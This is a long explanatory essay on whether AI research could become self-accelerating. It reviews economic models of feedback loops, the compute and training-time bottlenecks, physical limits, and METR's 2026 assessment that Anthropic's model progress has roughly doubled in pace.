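The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the work. They follow a small improvement once around the loop and multiply together the elasticities of the steps. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

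With their figures, the loop has three steps:

1. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
2. Each extra ECI point raises research productivity by some percentage, x.
3. A 1% rise in research effort eventually produces a 1% gain in efficiency.

The loop sustains itself if each improvement leads to a larger one. This requires 0.065 × x to exceed 1, so x must be more than about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research over 15% more productive.

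The figure in step 1 comes from the relationship between ECI scores and the computing power used for training. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise the score by as much as an equivalent increase in computing power. The figure in step 3 comes from recent history, in which efficiency, staff and computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year.

There is very little evidence for step 2. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear productivity gain at that time. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Meeting the threshold would have required a more than ninefold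 gain.

The 9% estimate is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain. Research also speeds up by less than the engineers do, because labour is only one input.

On the other hand, the average could understate the recent effect. If the first 12 of the 16 points had doubled productivity and the last four had doubled it again, the average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last four would have added 19%, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since both of those early models were too weak to help with research at all. Their model therefore doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

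The threshold is also uncertain, because published estimates of annual efficiency gains range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If research inputs still triple each year, a tenfold gain would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, and the current estimate of 9% would exceed it. A 2.5-fold gain, one estimate for the largest models, would put the threshold at 18%.

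Recent changes in how companies do research may have raised the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, while efficiency is not, each unit of effort produces less than Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

### Why Naam's figure is lower

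Naam uses Cunningham and colleagues' model to show the strength of the loop. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while their figures imply about 1.7 times.

If the values in steps 1 and 3 stay the same, a shortfall of five to ten times means that each ECI point raises research productivity by only 1.5% to 3%. Productivity would then have risen by 27% to 60% over the 16 points between the two Claude models, rather than quadrupling.

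A lower estimate of how much AI helps workers can explain most of this difference. According to Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Replacing the fourfold gain with that range gives about 2 to 4% per ECI point, so the loop would be roughly 3.5 to 7 times too weak. If Naam is right that AI produces much less useful research than its activity suggests, the loop would be weaker still.

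The survey may be a better guide to typical technical work, but Anthropic's engineers are closer to the research that matters here. They also get better models earlier, and perhaps have more reason to be enthusiastic about them. A shortfall of less than a factor of two seems too optimistic to me as an average over the whole period, but a factor of five to ten is more pessimistic than it needs to be, given the present data. The direction of change matters more than either figure, because a loop that is five times too weak today could strengthen quickly if AI starts to do whole research projects.

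A loop that can't sustain itself still adds to progress as long as companies keep hiring researchers and buying chips. Let s be the strength of the loop as a fraction of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. If s stays constant and outside inputs grow steadily, the model implies that efficiency's long-run growth rate is 1/(1 − s) times what those inputs would produce alone. Cunningham and colleagues' figures give an s of about 0.6, which makes long-run growth 2.5 times as fast. Naam's range gives an s between 0.1 and 0.2, for growth 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast.

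Some of this extra growth is presumably already in the current trend, so adding all of it to a forecast would count some of it twice. Neither of the two estimates implies an explosion at the loop's current strength, but they still have very different consequences for a trend-based forecast.

### Many weak researchers and one strong one

Substituting L = C·A into Jones's equation treats better AI as more AI of the same quality. Ord points out that the result is an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely an explosion in the amount of labour rather than in intelligence. He regards it as a lower bound on what could happen, because the AIs doing the research could also work on making their successors smarter.

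Ho and Whitfill make the same distinction with an extreme example. An infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. They think including intelligence could make an explosion more or less likely. A smarter researcher may be worth many ordinary ones, which would raise r. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r if intelligence were the output that counted.

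Tadepalli builds a model around this distinction. Under Jones's equation, a large enough group of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford. This is implausible, because adding students helps with work they can already do, such as running routine experiments, but not with problems that require an insight none of them would have.

The model therefore divides AI research into tasks and gives AI two ways to improve:

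- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all.
- Efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. This includes doing a task better as well as doing it more cheaply.

AI's efficiency and the share of research tasks it can perform must both rise fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. If AI can perform only half of the tasks, people must still do the rest, which limits total research output however efficient AI becomes. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how easily extra work on one task makes up for less work on another, the limit is about six times what people would produce by themselves. If AI can perform 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. If extra work on one task can't make up for less work on another at all, the limits fall to two times and ten times, respectively.

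Suppose capability improves but efficiency does not. A company has 1,000 human researchers, and its chips can run the equivalent of 1,000 more. As AI learns to do more tasks, the company can use the chips for more kinds of work, but it still has the equivalent of only 2,000 researchers. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so a workforce that has stopped growing eventually makes slower progress.

Efficiency and capability improvements each have their own version of r. For efficiency, doubling total research effort must more than double the AI labour that the chips can supply. For capability, it must more than double the limit that human-only tasks place on research. Whether the acceleration can last depends on the lower of the two values.

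Tadepalli estimates the efficiency value mainly from the fall in computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, combined with evidence from training. Efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year on this measure, while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. The resulting value is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

No public list shows which AI research tasks a model can perform, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. The method assumes that a model can do all tasks up to a certain length and none that are longer. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still requires humans. Tadepalli then counts only the part of the recent trend that comes from better software and gets a capability value of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

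Tadepalli then draws 200,000 random combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges. Capability and efficiency both improve fast enough in 49% of the draws. In 37% only capability does, in 7% only efficiency does, and in the remaining 7% neither does.

The 49% figure depends on the ranges that Tadepalli chose and on the model being correct, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more useful result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. No draw leads to an explosion when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its range, but 85% do when it is in the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

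The capability estimate is probably less secure than it looks, because it relies on METR's benchmark tasks. Naam finds a gap between time horizons on benchmarks and in real use. A constant gap would not affect Tadepalli's calculation, which uses only the time horizon's growth rate. But Naam also reports that the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If the other inputs stayed the same, lengthening the doubling time from 131 days to about 450 would reduce the capability value to 1. A few months of data from one company are not enough to show that the doubling time has lengthened that much.

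Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes an explosion look easier. But it also leaves out possibilities that could speed one up. It assumes that some tasks always require humans, although their share keeps shrinking, so it can't describe what happens after full automation. And if AI became better than any human at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as greater efficiency on that task. One excellent choice could save years of work that a larger workforce would otherwise spend on worse ideas.

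### Better at AI research but not at other work

All of these conditions concern AI's ability to do AI research. A superintelligence would also have to outperform people at nearly all other intellectual work, and faster progress in AI research doesn't guarantee that.

Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which produces value in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into algorithmic progress, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness in other fields did not accelerate.

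Broad capability will also accelerate only if efficiency gains keep carrying over to it. Suppose the exponent φ is 1.2, so algorithms are accelerating, but each 1% gain in efficiency reduces by 0.3% the extent to which further gains carry over. The exponent for broad capability is then 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9, so growth in broad capability slows down.

One reason to expect such a split is that AI research, like programming and much of mathematics, provides quick, clear feedback. Chan and colleagues note that progress in biology may depend more on real-world feedback, which is slower, noisier or more expensive. Better algorithms may not make up for missing real-world data.

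Bottlenecks can also occur within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that models now generally beat human experts who are given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, but often fail at complex debugging. If AI speeds up only some parts of the work, the other parts soon limit overall progress, so growth may speed up only briefly.

Some improvements also have a limit. If a program runs at 50% of a chip's potential speed, research can at most double its speed on that chip. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have far more room left to improve. AI's long-run effect on research therefore depends heavily on which kind of improvement it is good at finding.

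Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, but they don't expect the two to remain completely separate. A system working only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use them. Either discovery could help in fields where data are scarce.

An acceleration in benchmark scores would be ambiguous evidence about superintelligence, because many benchmarks test programming and mathematics, where narrow progress would show up first. Scores on them could rise well above the trend while progress in medicine, management or experimental science stayed close to it.

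## How computing power and waiting times limit the loop

Most estimates of r include research labour but leave out the other things research needs. An AI company that suddenly had a million capable AI researchers would still have the same chips for experiments, and the researchers would still have to wait for results. Either constraint could stop progress from accelerating even if r is above 1.

### When thinkers wait for machines

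Suppose a company's computers can run 100 experiments a week, every idea needs one experiment, and each researcher has two ideas a week. Fifty researchers keep the computers busy. If 5,000 equally good AI researchers replace them, they have 10,000 ideas a week, but the company can still test only 100. The larger workforce can speed up progress only by choosing better ideas to test. If one tested idea in twenty used to work and now all of them do, progress is 20 times as fast, but more thinking can't make it any faster.

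Economists measure this kind of limit with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how easily one input can replace another, in this case research labour and computing power for experiments. If σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra labour adds nothing once all the computing power is in use. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. If σ is between 0 and 1, extra labour helps, but total research effort has a ceiling while computing power stays fixed.

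The ceiling varies greatly with σ. The table gives the most that an unlimited supply of AI labour could achieve under the standard formula, if labour and computing power start with equal weight.

| σ | Maximum research effort, as a multiple of the starting level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 512 |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 research note from the organisation Forethought, uses the value in the fourth row. It finds that unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast, so a decade of progress would take four months. A shortage of computing power can therefore rule out self-sustaining acceleration and still allow progress much faster than the trend.

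### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at four leading AI companies by looking at how the companies responded as computing power became cheaper relative to staff. Their data start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek, and end in 2024, giving only 27 yearly observations. σ is above 1 if companies use over 1% more computing power per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power.

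One version of the model counts raw computing power and estimates σ at 2.58, which means researchers and computing power can easily replace each other. The other counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and estimates σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. In this second version, adding any number of researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

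The two versions give different results because they assume different sizes for a useful experiment. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies used far more of it per employee. In the first version, companies appear to be replacing expensive staff with cheap computing power. In the second, experiments have to grow along with the largest models, which grew so quickly that the cost of one experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests they had no good substitute.

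Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". For the same company and year, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of research and development computing power and final training runs used 10%. Differences in definition may explain part of the gap. The size of the ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

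The first estimate is also sensitive to how the price of computing power is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculate it differently, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold, but only by about one standard error. They nevertheless describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried.

Whether σ is above or below 1 matters because it changes the condition for an explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion depends on whether r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, past discoveries would have to make new ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could have started an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, and the record of rising research effort in other industries supports their view.

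### Can small experiments predict large ones?

The main reply to the pessimistic version is that researchers rarely need to test an idea at full size. They can train a series of small models, plot performance against computing power, and extend the curve to full size. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, the chips needed for one full-size test can run a thousand small ones.

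Whitfill and Wu allow for this and show that a fixed saving doesn't change their conclusion. It gives the company a one-time, thousandfold increase in experiments, after which the number stops rising while the AI workforce continues to grow. To keep the number rising, researchers would have to learn from smaller and smaller tests, at a ten-thousandth of full size and then a hundred-thousandth. More efficient algorithms don't achieve this by themselves, because they improve the full-size model as much as the test, so the gap between them stays the same.

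AI researchers might find ways to shrink the tests, since designing informative experiments is itself a research problem. But some discoveries show their value only at large scale. Chan and colleagues cite the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power but relatively small gains when it uses little. A company that relied on small tests could easily have underrated it. Josephson, in *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest essay for Epoch AI, treats this as a central issue in the debate.

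Computing power and waiting times probably limit some kinds of research more than others. An engineer can check whether new code runs faster with a short test, while testing a new network design may require a long training run. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes little time and computing power. That would produce rapid early progress in making models run more efficiently, followed by slower progress on designs that need large experiments.

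The same issue affects the estimates of r. Chan and colleagues note that if past software gains depended partly on growth in computing power, r would be lower than the historical estimates in a period when computing power is fixed or growing slowly.

### Ord's singularity theorem

Computing power limits how much research can happen at once. Generation time, the time taken to complete one round of the loop, limits how often the results can improve the next round. The usual growth equations have no term for generation time, so in them a gain in capability speeds up research immediately.

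Ord compares the AI loop to a microphone placed too close to a loudspeaker. With 30 metres between them, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. The steps are so short that an equation can ignore them and still describe the noise well. In AI research a step can take months, so ignoring the steps changes the result.

Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

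- The total T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, even though the number of rounds is infinite.
- The gains in capability from all the rounds add up to more than any fixed limit.

A process that fails one condition can't make up for it by doing better on the other. The table compares two loops that start with a capability of 2 and a first round of six months. In the first loop, every round takes six months and squares capability. In the second, each round takes half as long as the one before and adds 1 to capability.

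| Rounds completed | Squaring loop: months elapsed | Squaring loop: capability | Halving loop: months elapsed | Halving loop: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | 256 | 10.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 24 | 65,536 | 11.25 | 6 |
| 5 | 30 | 4.3 billion | 11.6 | 7 |
| 10 | 60 | about 10³⁰⁸ | 11.99 | 12 |

The squaring loop's capability never becomes infinite, because the loop completes only a finite number of rounds before any date and each round adds a finite amount. The halving loop's capability is only 12 after ten rounds, but it does become infinite, because the loop completes infinitely many rounds within 12 months. To reach 100, the halving loop needs a 98th round shorter than the time light takes to cross an atom, which is too fast for any physical research process.

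The rounds also have to shorten quickly enough for their total time to stay finite. If the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, the total still grows without limit, so the rounds would have to shorten faster than that.

Ord's result makes a mathematical singularity much less plausible, but growth could still be very fast. The squaring loop grows faster than any exponential. Its doubling time falls from six months in the first round to about 11 days in the fifth, and an observer who measured only doubling times might expect a singularity soon. Ord considers growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity to be the default when rounds have realistic lengths, although it occurs only in a narrow range of cases with continuous equations.

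Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speedup, with no further acceleration, would bring many of the same dangers.

### Training runs

The longest wait in AI research is probably for training. According to Chan and colleagues, the training run for a leading model can take three months or more. If every round of the loop needed such a run, there could be at most four rounds a year, however fast the AI researchers thought. But if each of those four rounds tripled algorithmic efficiency, it would still rise 81-fold in a year, compared with roughly threefold a year recently.

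Companies could shorten training by using better algorithms to reach the same capability with less computing power. Cutting a run from 13 weeks to one on the same chips would require a 13-fold gain in efficiency. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements double training efficiency about every four and a half months. A 13-fold gain would therefore take about 17 months at the recent pace, or less than two months if progress were ten times as fast. Companies could not also use that gain to make the model more capable.

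Developers can also avoid retraining from scratch by improving an existing model, either with further training or with better scaffolding, the software that lets the model use tools and organise its work. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, but Ord doubts that this would lead far while the underlying model stays the same. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would slow progress but that workarounds like these could still allow an explosion.

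If generation time falls to a minimum, Ord expects capability to grow exponentially at the human pace at first, then at an increasing rate as AI shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, growth may settle into a new and much faster exponential, which levels off only as capability nears some limit. For example, if each round improves capability by 50%, a six-month loop gives 2.25-fold growth a year and a one-month loop gives 130-fold growth. This assumes that the percentage gain per round stays the same, so AI's growing research ability must keep up with the growing difficulty of the research.

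Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training by trial and error. These figures would help forecasters a good deal. If each generation brings larger gains but generations still arrive several months apart, progress is accelerating but has a speed limit that faster thinking can't remove.

### Data and human-only tasks

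Developers have trained language models mainly on text from the internet. Chan and colleagues report that people are not producing new text fast enough to sustain today's pace beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own successful attempts, and they can do the same in AI research wherever a computer can score the result.

Ord mentions that facts about particular situations, and skills that people can't put into words, are not available in this way. An AI system has to observe a new material to learn how it ages, or a particular factory to learn how it works, and a faster processor doesn't make the material age faster. Even with infinite efficiency, an AI might therefore remain worse than people at some work that provides no clear signal of success. A singularity in efficiency would then not produce a superintelligence.

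Better algorithms could reduce the data shortage by learning more from the same data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress already does this, in which case data may not become a bottleneck. The argument is more convincing for subjects with some existing data than for those with almost none.

Tasks that only people can do would limit the loop in a similar way, but a limit that looks decisive at one level of automation can become almost irrelevant a little later if AI keeps taking over those tasks. In Tadepalli's model, research output can reach at most about six times the human level when AI can do half of the tasks, and about 134,000 times when it can do 99%.

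Progress in this model can accelerate indefinitely even though AI never takes over the last task. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about substitution between tasks, this requires each doubling of research effort to reduce the share of human-only tasks by at least 24%, for example from 10% to 7.6%. If the share falls more slowly, people eventually hold progress back. Nobody has measured this rate directly, and the last few tasks could be the hardest to automate.

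### Chips, factories and the wider economy

A superintelligence could increase the supply of computing power by designing better chips for existing factories, developing new ways of making chips, and helping to build more factories and power stations. Companies could then train larger models and run more AI researchers and experiments, which would ease the limits on a loop based on software alone.

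These loops are slower than the software loop because new hardware typically depends on years-long manufacturing and construction cycles. AI already helps to design chips, and new designs for existing factories are probably the quickest of the hardware gains. Replacing the production technology takes much longer. Ord expects, for example, that it would take decades to develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on modern chips. A superintelligence might finish the design work quickly, but the machines would still have to be built and made to work reliably.

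In one economic loop, better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues regard it as self-evident that this is already happening at individual companies. They show that an acceleration can sustain itself if the combined strength of the software and economic loops exceeds 1, even when neither is strong enough alone. They roughly estimate the software loop at 0.6, so the economic loops would have to contribute more than 0.4. They don't estimate the strength of the economic loops, which depends on five other quantities, including how much output rises when AI gets better. Even if the sum were above 1, we wouldn't know how soon the acceleration would become noticeable, because the chips have to be made first.

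Computing power has grown partly because companies have spent a rising share of their own and their investors' money on chips, and that share can't rise forever. Beyond some point, the supply of chips can grow only as fast as the industries that make and power them. Growth would then depend on how quickly AI and robots could expand those industries.

Automating production may be a stronger route to rapid economic growth than automating research. Trammell and Korinek reviewed economic models and found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it alone. An AI that could do research but not operate a factory would depend on people to build its hardware. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates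 that feedback loops outside software would take perhaps five to 20 years, compared with a few months for improvements in algorithms. Even the slower loops would be fast enough to matter for forecasts that put the singularity in the 2040s.

The loops can also reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors, including software and hardware, in which advances in one raise productivity in the others. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. In the model, growth becomes faster than exponential if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Software research doesn't have to meet this condition alone, because cheaper chips can make up for some of the difficulty of finding better algorithms.

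In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. This result holds even when some tasks are hard to automate, if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

This result is most useful for showing how little automation the simulation requires outside software. The six-year date is much less reliable. The simulation uses continuous equations of the kind Ord criticises, with no minimum time for building a factory or training a model, so they must stop being accurate before that date. With realistic delays, the same feedback could still make growth faster than exponential, but the steepest part of the curve would come later and be less steep. The simulation also assumes that software research is fully automated from the start, so the six years don't include the time needed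 to reach full automation.

### Physical limits

Every feedback loop eventually runs into the limits of energy and matter. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) turns some of these limits into conditions that an operator could check. A data center has limits on how much power it can draw, how fast it can remove heat, and how fast its chips can move data. If these limits cap how fast a system can improve, its capability can't become infinite in a finite time.

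This is correct but excludes very little, because Jafari and colleagues define a runaway as growth to infinity. A system that improves at a constant hundred times today's speed also satisfies the condition. The caps can also rise, because a company can build another data center or find an algorithm that achieves more with the same power.

A more basic limit comes from thermodynamics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on 700 watts. If each operation erases about a thousand bits, the chip uses over 200,000 times the minimum energy.

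That leaves room for about 18 doublings of energy efficiency. They would take 36 years at one doubling every two years, but four and a half years if AI cut the doubling time to three months. This estimate depends on a guess about how many bits each operation erases, and computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use less energy than the limit. Better algorithms could add further gains, because Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit but doesn't limit how much a system can achieve with each one.

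Progress may stop well before then. Ord lists several lower ceilings, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and the data available for training. An AI that reached one of these might be unable to get past it, so two intelligence explosions with different starting points could end at very different levels.

The most distant limit on Ord's list is the supply of resources. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and nothing can travel to the others faster than light. The volume of space within reach therefore grows at most with the cube of time, which is slower than any exponential. An expanding superintelligence would eventually fall below today's exponential trends, but only after it had used most of the solar system's resources.

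## Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

Most estimates of the feedback loop's strength come from years when people did nearly all AI research. Finding out whether AI has since begun to speed up that research requires current data, which AI companies mostly keep private. In November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside assessment so far, after working for eleven weeks with internal data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The public evidence is fairly good for the faster pace but much weaker for AI being the main cause.

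### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of how METR worked. A small team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to them.

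The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the rate at which AECI scores rose after October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |
| Values that would not have surprised METR | 1.3 to 3 |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
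| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The interval around 1.9 makes the estimate look more precise than it is. According to Brinsa, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed produces estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger.

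METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. METR's overall judgement of about 2 draws on other evidence too, and not everyone on the team shared it. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to other work.

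METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

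AI was mostly helping people do research rather than doing it alone. METR reports that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described early signs of such contributions.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, which would be the most useful evidence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in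 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

METR disclosed several facts that bear on its independence. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and later declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

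Anthropic's own estimate had been only slightly lower. In its August risk report, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It said it was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured further gains. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

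METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, so whether Anthropic had passed a limit of exactly 2 was largely a matter of judgement.

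### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The calculation has three steps:

1. **From the overall pace to methods.** Capability rises because companies use more computing power for training and because they find better methods. Cotra assumes that growth in computing power has not sped up, so better methods must supply all the extra progress. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To raise the total from two units to four, methods must contribute three units, which is three times as many as before. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 because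 the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. **From methods to labour.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, and that the supply of the latter has not sped up. In the simple formula Cotra uses, the speed of finding methods then rises with the square root of labour. Finding methods 2 to 3 times as fast requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.
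3. **From the start of the acceleration to now.** Faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Cotra assumes that hiring continues at roughly the old rate, so AI has to provide a growing uplift just to hold the new pace. After several months, the necessary uplift may be about 10 times.

The third step can matter quickly. If methods used to become three times as efficient every year and now improve 2.5 times as fast, after six months they are about 2.3 times as efficient as they would have been on the old trend. Researchers are working on problems they would otherwise not have reached for many months.

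A tenfold labour uplift is also worth more than having ten times as many employees, because they would duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Cotra compares the uplift to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes elsewhere.

The result depends heavily on the pace used to calculate it. The next table applies the first two steps to METR's wider range, on the assumption that computing power supplied between a third and a half of the earlier progress. This assumption reproduces Cotra's 2.5 to 3.

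| Overall pace | Speed of improvement in methods | Labour uplift at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

The low end describes researchers with very good tools, while the high end would mean that AI had already transformed the company's research.

The second step is the weakest, because economists disagree about how easily labour can replace computing power. Cotra's formula corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. If σ were 0.83, methods could improve two to three times as fast with a labour uplift of about 4.5 to 12, which is not very different from what Cotra's formula gives. If σ were 0.5, no amount of labour could make methods improve more than twice as fast. A doubled pace would then need another explanation, such as more computing power for experiments or better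 use of it. Conversely, if METR is right about both the pace and its cause, a shortage of computing power is not yet as severe a limit as some models predict.

Cotra notes that a tenfold uplift is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls in October, staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. But they voted with emoji reactions on Slack, where colleagues could see their votes, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure could also easily be several times too high or too low, so its closeness to the poll result adds little support to either estimate.

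### What the companies measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several measures of AI's part in their work.

| Measure | Company and date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by AI | Anthropic, May 2026 | over 80% |
| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Output with AI relative to output without it, by staff estimate | Anthropic, March 2026 | 4 times |
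| Work done by agents for each day of human research work | OpenAI, September 2026 | 3 days |
| Research tasks of two to four hours that agents completed without help | OpenAI, November 2026 | 46% |

The Anthropic figures come from *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June. As Tom's Hardware pointed out, they are unaudited, and Anthropic released them days after filing to go public. Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that the true gain in March was probably somewhat below the fourfold estimate.

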